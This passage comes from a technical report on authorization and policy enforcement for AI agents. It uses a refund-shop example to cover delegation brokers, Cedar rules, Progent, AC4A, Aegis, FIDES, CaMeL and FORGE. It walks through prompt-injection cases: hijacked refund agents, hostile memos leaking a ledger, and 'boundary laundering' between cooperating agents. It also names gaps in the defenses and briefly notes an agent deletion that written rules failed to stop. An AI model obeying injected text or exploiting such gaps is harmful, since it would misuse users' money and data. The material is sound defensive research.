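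**What MCP leaves open.** The specification sets no policy for individual tools or their arguments, but a server's developer can add one, because the server may determine the required scopes from a request's arguments. The shop could require an extra scope, `refunds:large`, for refunds over €100. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from Permit.io, argues that OAuth provides the framework for delegated access, but that deciding whether to allow each call requires policy beyond scopes. Permit.io sells software for such policies, but the specification's text supports the article's argument.

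Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a scope, the client is supposed to ask for a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This spares users repeated approvals, but an agent that needed `refunds:create` for one complaint may keep it for the next ten tasks unless the operator starts each task with a fresh token. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes this rule as one of six refinements in the July revision and says that none of them introduces a fundamentally new concept. He considers this a strength because companies can apply the login systems and practices they already have.

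### Passing authority from one agent to another

Agents often divide up a task. Suppose the support agent reads the complaint and leaves the payment to a second agent, which specialises in refunds. The authority should shrink at each step:

| Who | May do | On which orders | Up to | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Read, refund, message, change addresses, issue vouchers | All European orders | €500 | End of shift |
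| Support agent | Read, refund | 5307 and 5308 | €100 | 10:30 |
| Refund agent | Refund | 5307 | €40 | 10:05 |

If an attacker takes over the refund agent through text in the order's notes, they have a few minutes to refund €40 on that one order. If the agent had held a copy of Dana's token instead, the attacker could have refunded up to €500 on any European order until the end of her shift.

Token exchange can record this chain by placing one actor inside another:

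```
"sub": "dana@shop.example",
"act": { "sub": "refund-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } }
```

The outer actor is the one making the request. The inner entry shows who had the task before, but Jones and colleagues specify that services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the token when issuing it. If it checks only what Dana and the refund agent may do, the support agent's limits no longer apply, and the refund agent could receive authority over orders that the support agent was never allowed to access. The standard permits a narrower token at each exchange but does not require one.

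Standards for this are still in progress. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April, points out that existing standards supply parts such as the `act` field but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. The draft is one person's proposal, not an agreed standard. NIST, the US standards agency, also issued a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, and six government agencies issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in May.

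### Two brokers under attack

Two studies from August 2026 built software that narrows authority at each step and then attacked it. Both assume that the attacker fully controls what the model writes, so neither depends on how well a model resists prompt injection.

**Delegation Without Trust** (Dantuluri and Sundi) puts a broker between agents and their tools. Each agent proves its identity with a certificate that the platform issues to the running program. When one agent delegates to another, the broker creates a new, short-lived token tied to the recipient's certificate. The token contains a list of restrictions that the broker can add to but nobody can shorten. An HMAC signature, made with a secret only the broker has, exposes any change. Before each tool call, the broker checks that the signature is valid, that the token hasn't been revoked, that the right agent is presenting it, and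 that the call meets the restrictions. The whole program is about 160 lines of Python.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Four attack scenarios: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions, a compromised sub-agent | All succeed against a simple system with one shared token; the broker blocks all four |
| 11 direct attacks on the broker's design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token | The broker resists all 11 |
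| 200,000 random or altered tokens | The broker accepts none |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, over 2,000 simulated delegations | 8,100 with a shared token; 1.5 on average with the broker |
| Time for each decision | About 2.6 microseconds |

The large numbers are less impressive than they look. An HMAC signature is far too long to guess, so any broker that checks it correctly would reject 200,000 random tokens. The test can reveal a programming error, but trying more tokens would not make the design stronger. The figure of 8,100 is only the size of the simulated environment. Dantuluri and Sundi themselves say the useful finding is that a compromised sub-agent's reach depends on its task, not on the size of the environment.

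A broker that checks authority can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside the delegated task. For example, it would let a hijacked refund agent make an undeserved €40 refund on order 5307. The broker also fails if the attacker can present the victim's certificate. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this case, and the stolen token worked, as they had expected.

They also checked four widely used ways of building agents against their eight security requirements. Three programming frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the requirements by default, and MCP met some in part. They ran an attack only on LangGraph and judged the others from their code or documentation. Their two tables differ on whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit records, so the MCP result is best read as a rough assessment.

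Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code. They tested it without a live model, on an abstract list of tools and resources. A real broker has to translate each tool call into such a list, and a mistake in that translation would undo the protection.

**Bounded Agents.** Muruaga's system attaches a signed record to each session. The record contains a scope with four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When an agent delegates, the infrastructure combines the delegating agent's scope with the one set for the recipient's role:

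```
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = ( R₁ ∩ R₂,  A₁ ∩ A₂,  D₁ ∩ D₂,  X₁ ∪ X₂ )
```

The formula intersects the permissions and combines the prohibitions (∪ means everything in either set), so permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only grow. Because it handles resources and actions separately, the result may not preserve which action goes with which resource, as with orders 5307 and 5308. An optional table in Muruaga's system lets the operator restore that link for a given task.

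The record also includes budgets, such as one for irreversible actions. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one agent in the chain to the next. The proof depends on counting what earlier agents have spent against each agent's budget. If the shop sets a budget of €100 and the support agent has used €70, the refund agent can spend at most €30. If the refund agent started with a new €100 instead, the support agent could escape the limit by delegating. The theorem covers a single chain, so two refund agents working side by side could each spend the remaining €30 unless the system keeps one shared total.

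Before each action, the system checks six things: the agent's identity; its scope, budget and earlier actions; whether the request belongs to the current session; whether it has any required approval; whether the log is available; and whether the action fits the declared task. Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 cases, many of them from two public collections of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In the AgentDojo attack tests, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a fully compromised model.

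| Attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out, in four AgentDojo settings | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data, InjecAgent (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through one permitted action, InjecAgent (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

In AgentDojo runs with a live model, the protection reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approval. The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls on an idle laptop, not counting the network or the model.

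These results are weaker evidence about delegation than the study's subject suggests. The rule against forbidden combinations is the main cause of the drop in stolen data, and the check against the declared task is the main cause of the drop in destroyed and changed records. Both safeguards would work for a single agent. The evidence on delegation itself is the proof and 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, in which the system correctly allowed 23 requests and refused the other 76. Muruaga wrote those scenarios. He also wrote the 23 attacks, which were designed to defeat the system using knowledge of how it works. By design, the system does not stop one of them, which reads data in one session and sends it out in another.

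Narrowing does not help in the 60.4% of cases where the attacker needs only one action and the agent has permission for it. Muruaga's system does not inspect arguments, so it cannot distinguish a refund to the right customer from one to the wrong customer if both are within scope. Telling them apart requires rules about the individual call.

### One agent, several people

The approaches so far assume that an agent acts for one person at a time. The exchanged token has one subject, and the chains described by Muruaga and by Dantuluri and Sundi each start with one human. But an agent in a shared chat channel takes instructions from everyone there.

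Suppose Dana, a trainee and Priya, the finance manager, share a channel with the agent. Priya may read the shop's accounts and the others may not. The operator has several ways to decide what the agent may do, and each has a serious fault:

| Whose rights apply | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Only those that everyone in the channel has | Priya cannot use the agent for the accounts, and each new member can reduce what it does |
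| Those that anyone in the channel has | The trainee can have the agent read the accounts |
| Those of whoever sent the latest message | The agent reads the accounts for Priya and posts the answer where the trainee can see it |

Using the latest sender's rights also fails to protect data that the agent has already read in the session. After the agent reads the accounts for Priya, the figures remain in the text that the model works from. If Dana asks about them an hour later in a private message handled in the same session, the model can answer from that text without making a tool call, so the intermediary receives no request to check.

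The trainee can also influence what the agent does with Priya's authority. The trainee might write that all of last week's refunds need to go out again. If Priya then asks the agent to finish the outstanding work, it may reissue those refunds with her authority. The token correctly names Priya as the subject, even though the trainee suggested the refunds.

An operator can avoid most of this by giving each person a separate session with its own token, memory and private replies, but that removes much of the reason for having the agent in the channel. Where people need to share a session, the safest rule is to limit the agent to what every one of them may see and do, and to handle anything more sensitive in a separate session. Neither broker study tests a shared session, and neither token exchange nor the MCP specification defines how to combine the rights of several users in one request.

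## Deciding whether a single call is allowed

When the shop's runner has built a frozen refund request and knows whom the agent is acting for, it submits both to a policy. A common procedure uses two kinds of rule. A permit rule describes requests that may go ahead, and a forbid rule describes requests that must not. The policy engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. It refuses everything else, including requests that nobody foresaw:

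```
allowed = (P1 ∪ P2 ∪ ...) − (F1 ∪ F2 ∪ ...)

P1, P2 ... = the requests that each permit rule matches
F1, F2 ... = the requests that each forbid rule matches
```

Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source, follows this procedure. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and the context, such as an amount. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine refuses by default, lets a forbid rule override any permit rule, and gives the same answer whatever order the rules are in. The proof covers the engine and cannot show that a shop has written the rules it intended. In Rego, another widely used policy language, policy authors have to write even the default refusal themselves.

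### A refund policy in Cedar

Suppose a customer writes to the support agent about order 5307, for which she paid €120. The shop refunds customers up to €100 at a time. The adapter's schema already enforces that cap, but the shop wants a higher limit for clerks, so it moves the cap into the policy:

```
// Rule 1: customers may have refunds on their own orders, up to €100
permit (
  principal is Customer,
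  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
  context.amount <= 10000
};

// Rule 2: nobody may refund more than remains of the payment
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount > resource.refundable };
```

The runner takes the principal from the customer's login and the details of the order from the shop's database. The model controls only the order number and the amount. Three calls give these results:

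| Call | Rule 1 (permit) | Rule 2 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 on order 5307 | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| €900 on order 5307 | Doesn't match: over €100 | Matches: she paid €120 | Deny |
| €40 on another customer's order | Doesn't match: not her order | Doesn't match | Deny |

No rule covers other customers' orders, so nothing permits the last call and Cedar refuses it. With each decision, Cedar returns a list of the rules that determined it. Here the list would contain rule 2 for the €900 call and be empty for the last one.

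Rule 2 applies to everybody, so it stays in force if the shop later adds a permit rule for clerks. Cedar's guide to writing policies recommends identifiers that nobody will ever reuse, because a new user who is given a former user's name also gets every permission still attached to it.

Small mistakes are easy to make even in rules this short. In an example for a similar refund tool, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for `context.input.amount < 500`, so it does not allow a refund of exactly $500. AWS also warns that `unless` does not grant permission. If a rule forbids refunds unless the customer owns the order, a customer who owns the order still needs a permit rule to refund it.

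Applying the intersection rule to several parties' authority needs care in Cedar. If the task template, the user, the agent service and the resource owner each contributed a permit rule, any one of them would be enough to allow a call, so the result would be the union of their permissions. To get the intersection, the shop has to put all four conditions in one permit rule, express the extra limits as forbid rules, or evaluate each party's policy separately and require all of them to allow the call.

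*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of this into a proxy that uses Cedar. The data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum permissions, and only that policy can grant them. Each agent also has its own policy, which can restrict those permissions but not add to them. The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, so an agent can't escape its own policy by claiming to be another.

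### A limit that needs memory

Under rule 1, a hijacked agent could still make a hundred permitted refunds to a hundred customers. The shop can add a daily total:

```
// Rule 3: the agent may refund no more than €1,000 a day
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.refundedToday + context.amount > 100000 };
```

Cedar keeps no state between requests, so the runner has to track the total and include it in the context of each request. If the agent has already refunded €980 today, the €40 call on order 5307 now fails, because 98,000 + 4,000 cents is more than 100,000.

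The refund total must be accurate when Cedar decides. Suppose it is €940 and two €40 requests arrive together. If the runner reads the total for both requests before updating it, Cedar checks a total of €980 each time and allows both, bringing total refunds to €1,020. The runner can prevent this by checking and reserving the amount in one indivisible step, then releasing the reservation if the payment fails.

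A missing total is more dangerous. If the database that stores it is down and the runner sends the request without `refundedToday`, rule 3 produces an error, and Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Rule 1 still matches, so the refund goes out with no daily limit. Cedar's designers chose to skip such rules because otherwise adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could make it refuse every request. That choice is reasonable for a website, but a poor one for a runner that pays out money. Cedar reports the errors with its decision, so the runner can treat any error as a refusal. The shop could also move the condition into rule 1, where an error means that the rule permits nothing.

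### Progent: rules drafted for each task

The shop's agent does one job, so a few fixed rules can cover it. A general assistant might book a flight and then reconcile a budget, and no single policy suits both. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task.

A Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the call. As in Cedar, forbid rules override allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it receives any outside text. It may then propose changes as the agent gathers more information.

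In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model that drafts the policy proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the drafting model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which may trick the drafting model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding too.

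Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not:

```
narrowing:  A(new) ⊆ A(old)
expansion:  anything else

A(P) = every call that policy P allows
```

Progent automatically applies proposals that only narrow permissions and sends any that expand them for approval. If a proposal changed a refund limit from `amount <= 4000` to `amount <= 10000`, the solver could find the counterexample 4001, which only the new limit allows. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one still counts as an expansion.

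Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model from 2024, as both the agent and the drafting model.

| How Progent handled the policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| Kept the first draft throughout | 2.5% |
| Accepted every proposed change | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first draft and every expansion | 0% |

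The headline figure of 1.0% comes from runs that accepted every expansion, so the solver's verdict did not affect it. The figure instead measures how well GPT-4o drafts rules. Denying every expansion did slightly better on security. The 0% figure depends on a careful reviewer who would refuse, for example, to add a malicious address to the list of recipients. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

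On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. They don't report how much delay Progent adds, but it must add some, because it consults a model after each tool call to decide whether to change the policy.

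Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5% when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Progent has fewer attacks to prevent when the model itself resists injection better.

Progent assumes that the user's own request is harmless. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user pasted in the malicious prompt, and a policy drafted from that prompt would presumably have allowed Claude to read the cloud keys. An operator can add fixed rules that apply to every task, and any call those rules forbid stays forbidden. But a call they don't mention passes to the task's policy, which can allow it, so Shi and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they claim that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do.

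### AC4A: permissions on resources

Progent attaches its rules to tools, so if three tools can read a calendar, the policy needs a rule for each. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the data, arranged in a hierarchy like folders on a disk. A permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every day in June, whichever tool the agent uses.

For each call, a function written by the application's developer lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted, and allows the call only if nothing is left:

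```
need       = { read June, read July }
have       = { read June }
remaining  = { read July }    so AC4A refuses the call
```

The remainder is also a useful error message, because it tells the user exactly which permission is missing.

AC4A can apply the same permissions to an agent that works through a web browser. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent isn't allowed to see. Any part that the configuration doesn't mention stays visible, which is the opposite of Cedar's default. If a website redesign renames the calendar, the old configuration may no longer match it, and the agent could see everything. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to keep the configuration up to date to be AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

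Sharma and Grossman evaluate AC4A through two demonstrations with GPT-5.4-mini, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the calls it was supposed to block, such as an attempt to read July's calendar with permission only for June. They do not report attack success, task completion or delay. They also acknowledge that the system cannot easily express a limit such as "checkout under 200 USD", so the shop would have to enforce its €100 cap elsewhere.

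### Aegis: scanning the arguments

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents Aegis, a firewall for agents that looks for signs of an attack in the call itself. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands hidden in database queries. If the arguments are nested more deeply or contain too many pieces of text to extract in full, Aegis flags the call as suspicious. It then applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

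| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues assembled | Aegis blocked all 48 |
| 500 harmless calls | Aegis wrongly stopped 6 (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 calls on a local machine | 8.3 milliseconds median; 99% took no more than 23.1 |

The 48 attacks use known techniques of the kind that the patterns describe, so the perfect score is little evidence that new ones would be caught, as Yuan and colleagues partly concede. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained `OR`, which attackers also use. At the same false-alarm rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would have about 12 wrongly stopped. Yuan and colleagues don't report task completion.

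Aegis allows calls that it rates as low or medium risk, so an attack that looks ordinary can pass, such as a €40 refund on another customer's order. The Cedar policy refuses that call because no rule permits it, so the attack does not have to be detected. A scanner such as Aegis is more useful for tools that have to accept free text, because their permitted values cannot be listed.

### Checks in products

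Microsoft released a public preview of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. The toolkit sits between an agent and its MCP tool servers and checks every call against rules written in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a simple format for settings. By Microsoft's own measurements, a check takes less than a millisecond for typical rules. The toolkit checks each call separately and cannot yet detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

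To argue for the toolkit, Microsoft tested agents whose only safeguard was written safety instructions. It used 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts and reported violations in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. The test supports Microsoft's point that instructions are not a security boundary, but the announcement gives no comparable rate for agents using the toolkit.

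A policy can't restrict a caller that is free to choose a different one. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. An agent sends the gateway a key and the name of a permission profile, and the gateway checks whether that profile may use the requested tool. The operator can bind each key to one profile. Otherwise, the caller chooses the profile, and someone who steals a minor test job's key can request the most powerful one available. If the key is bound, the thief gets only that job's permissions, which in Tuskira's sample cover a single tool.

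If the stolen key is not bound to a profile, it passes every check, and the gateway's log would show a permitted call. An operator can test for this fault by sending a request with a low-privilege key and the name of a high-privilege profile. A safer default would be to refuse any key that has no profile.

### Who writes the rules

One objection is that nobody can write every rule an organisation needs. Much of what organisations have written so far isn't enforceable. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers give to agents, which found that between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. The rules that failed to stop the PocketOS deletion were also written instructions.

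Default refusal reduces the work, because the shop has to describe only what the agent should do. Silverlock also suggests writing policies for types of task, so a shop that handles 10,000 complaints needs only one policy for them.

Models can draft the rules as well. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns an agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar. A conventional program checks each draft for syntax errors, references to arguments that don't exist, and rules that contradict each other, and the model revises the draft until it passes. *RAISE* (2026) trains models to write Cedar policies from plain-language requirements.

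These checks catch invalid rules, but a valid rule can still be wrong. AWS's `amount < 500` would pass all of them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic engine will apply a mistaken rule consistently. It recommends testing policies like other software, with scenarios written by somebody independent and with mutation tests. Independence matters because a model that misreads a requirement is likely to repeat the mistake in its own tests. In a mutation test, the tester deliberately alters a rule and checks whether any existing test fails. If the shop changed `<= 10000` to `< 10000` in rule 1, only a test with a refund of exactly €100 would fail.

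Records of what agents did can show where a policy needs revising. In what Silverlock calls the Grant Review Loop, software proposes removing a permission if it has gone unused in many successful tasks. It proposes adding one if a refusal keeps coinciding with failed work and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request. A person who owns the policy decides, and the change applies only to future tasks, so a hijacked agent cannot use the process to widen its own permissions.

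Unused permissions and repeated refusals can both mislead, because a permission may be there for a rare emergency and an attacker can trigger refusals on purpose. The records may also be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attempt to test history-dependent rules on existing agent logs, but those logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. A shop could not use such logs to find out how often a daily refund limit would have stopped legitimate work.

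### Rules see text, not effects

A policy engine evaluates a description of an action, which may not match what the action does. This mismatch is greatest for a shell tool. *Tether* (2026) presents Dogwood, a policy language derived from Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, a Dogwood rule can forbid it to upload a copy of a confidential server list. Every event from a general shell tool is a command string, so the rule can only approximate that restriction. For example, a rule that blocks the deletion command `rm` does not stop the agent from writing a short Python script that deletes the same files.

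Narrow operations largely solve this for actions such as refunds, because `issue_refund` has one effect and the fields in the frozen request describe it. The policy still relies on whoever translates calls into fields to do so accurately. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar function that claims to need only January's data but returns events up to mid-February. AC4A would find the permission for January and allow the call. For commands that can do almost anything, operating system controls are more reliable because they act on the file or connection itself.

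### What strict rules cost

A policy that refused every call would be secure but useless. Muruaga's system reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 13.9 percentage points. Millstone and colleagues, at the software company Redpanda Data, measured a larger loss. They compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that also had the Cedar-based proxy, using four models and simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow.

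| Over 3,621 trials | Without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action took effect | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent fulfilled the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The second row shows that the agent fulfilled considerably fewer requests with the proxy, but many of those it fulfilled without the proxy evidently involved exposing protected data. When Millstone and colleagues counted only permitted work that the agent finished without exposing such data, completion was 21.8 percentage points higher with the proxy. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.5 to 35.2 points, and language models judged whether the work was useful. The trials also left out the production system's controls on writing data and its procedure for human approval.

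How a system refuses a call affects how much work it blocks. Progent tells the agent why it refused and asks it to try another way, which helps an honest agent recover from a mistake. Millstone and colleagues' proxy returns only an uninformative failure, because a detailed reason also helps a hijacked agent find out what the policy allows. For the shop, "refunds over €100 need a clerk" reveals little, and an agent whose €120 refund was refused doesn't need to try €119, €118 and so on. A refusal that named another customer as the order's owner would disclose private information.

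### Letting a model judge intent

A language model that reads the whole conversation to judge whether a call makes sense might notice that a customer's story is inconsistent, which the Cedar policy cannot do. This approach also seems to avoid both the work of writing rules and their rigidity. But an attacker's email can influence the judging model as well as the agent. For this reason, Silverlock accepts inferred intent as one signal of risk but opposes using it to enforce a boundary.

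Having a model judge calls is also slow. *NOMOS* (2026), which proposes turning written policies into fixed checks, compares them with PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a model reads the full dialogue before every call that would change something. When PolicyGuard was reimplemented for *NOMOS*, it made simulated airline conversations take 74% longer on average and added 347 model calls over 250 simulations. A fixed check took microseconds and added none. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing design, but a model call is bound to take much longer than evaluating a few conditions.

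Models do better with a narrower job. *ToolGuardian* reports encouraging results from a model that received structured facts about a tool and explicit guidance, though each decision still costs money. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts, and fixed rules make the decision. In the shop, a model could read the complaint and record the reason as "damaged", "late" or "other", and a Cedar rule could permit refunds only for the first two. A customer who lies about damage would still get up to €100 back on her own order, but even a persuasive email could not raise the cap or refund another customer's order, because the model has no field for entering either change.

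## Stopping permitted calls from combining into a leak

Suppose the shop gives an agent two operations. `read_ledger` returns the month's accounts, and `message_support` opens a support case with the payment company. The agent needs both for its work, so the policy permits both. If the agent reads the ledger and pastes it into a support case, it sends the shop's accounts to outsiders without making a forbidden call.

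Permit and forbid rules that apply to each call separately cannot prevent such a leak. Forbidding either ledger reads or outside messages would stop legitimate work, and a filter that searches messages for figures from the ledger would miss any that the model had rounded or written out in words. Muruaga's system can forbid a combination of actions, such as sending any outside message after reading the ledger, but somebody has to list every dangerous combination beforehand. A more general rule needs a record of which data could have influenced each message.

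### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching a label to every piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses labels with two parts. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data. The integrity part marks the data as "trusted", or as "untrusted" if an outsider could have written any of it.

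A result inherits the strictest labels of its inputs. If Dana and Priya may read one file, and Priya and the accountant may read another, only Priya may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary:

```
label of x1 = (i1, R1)
label of x2 = (i2, R2)

label of anything made from both = (i, R1 ∩ R2)

i = trusted if i1 and i2 are both trusted, otherwise untrusted
R = the people who may read the data
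```

Before each call, the policy applies two rules:

```
Confidentiality:  C ⊆ R
Integrity:        i = trusted, if the action has consequences

C = the people who will receive the data
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in C is also in R. The set R comes from the label of the data that the call would send. The value of i combines the labels of the arguments with the label of everything the model had read when it chose the call. The two-step leak then goes like this:

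| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a request | (trusted, everyone) | (trusted, everyone) |
| The agent calls `read_ledger` | (untrusted, {Priya, accountant}) | (untrusted, {Priya, accountant}) |
| The agent calls `message_support` | The policy refuses the call | Unchanged |

The ledger is untrusted because it contains memos that customers wrote. The last call breaks both rules because the payment company's staff may not read the ledger, and a customer's memo could have prompted the call. Paraphrasing the ledger makes no difference, because everything the model writes gets the label of everything it has read. Costa and colleagues label the output this way because they cannot trace precisely which parts of the input influenced it.

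The confidentiality rule alone would stop a hostile memo from getting the ledger to anyone not allowed to read it, but the memo could still prompt a refund. With only the integrity rule, the agent could send the ledger to the payment company as long as it had read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues say such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional, which is reasonable if the user asked for it, but not if the agent misunderstood its task.

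### Hiding data from the model

An agent that applied only these rules could do very little after reading its first email. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding restricted data from the model. If a tool result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To send Priya the ledger, it writes `send_message(to="priya", text=#ledger_0)`, and FIDES fills in the text just before the call. The conversation keeps its permissive label because the model has read nothing secret or untrusted. FIDES can also check each argument separately, for instance requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

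Many tasks require reading the data. FIDES can give the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and store its answer in another variable. But sometimes the main model's next step depends on the answer. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES lets the main model get a yes or no from the quarantined model on whether there is a request. A hostile email can change the answer, but a yes or no cannot carry new instructions to the main model.

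A policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently because it carries only one bit. But twenty such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so an operator who relaxes the confidentiality rule for them also needs to limit their number.

FIDES tracks where data moves, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent opens a support case with the payment company only when the ledger shows a deficit. The company can then infer the deficit from the existence of the case, even if the case's text is fixed. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every externally visible call after the agent reads secret data.

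### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further and has the model write the whole plan before it sees any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, like the one in FIDES, extracts information from outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For a request to tell the finance team how much the shop refunded in September, the program might be:

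```
ledger = read_ledger("september")
total  = ask_quarantined("Add up the refunds", ledger)
message_finance(total)
```

Suppose a memo in the ledger contains an instruction to attach the accounts to a support case. The privileged model never receives the memo, so the memo cannot make it add a call to `message_support`. The memo could still cause the quarantined model to return a false total, or the whole ledger instead of a number.

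The interpreter limits that damage by tagging every value with its sources and permitted readers, much like the labels in FIDES. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that can inspect the tags. If the user had asked the agent to send the total to the payment company, the plan would contain a call to do so, but the interpreter could refuse it because `total` came from the ledger.

A refusal at that point wastes the work already done. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before it runs. Their extension translates the planned program into a diagram of its possible steps. A tool called a model checker then searches every path through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the extension describes the path to the privileged model, which can revise the plan. The check assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

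**Agents that call other agents.** In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found an attack on systems of several cooperating CaMeL agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address.

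The instruction didn't affect the first two agents, whose plans were already fixed. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hostile instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

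The proposed remedy splits each request between agents into instructions, which may not depend on the output of any tool, and data with its labels. The receiving agent's privileged model sees the data only as variable names.

**Gaps in the interpreter.** Peters-Gill and colleagues also report a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking. Consider a program that sets the recipient to "finance" and changes it to "support" if a memo contains the word "urgent". If the memo doesn't, the recipient can keep its trusted label even though the memo determined its value. The fix for boundary laundering relies on the same interpreter, so it has the same flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make information flow hard to analyse, and recommends a language designed for security.

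### Tracing influence through a graph

Unlike FIDES and CaMeL, which change how the agent works, FORGE leaves the agent as it is and records what it does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was called PCAS in a February 2026 version of the paper. FORGE builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A message from the model depends on everything in the conversation that the model received.

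Operators write the policy in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. Three rules are enough to stop the ledger leak:

```
Secret(e) :- LedgerResult(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)   :- ExternalSend(a), Secret(a).
```

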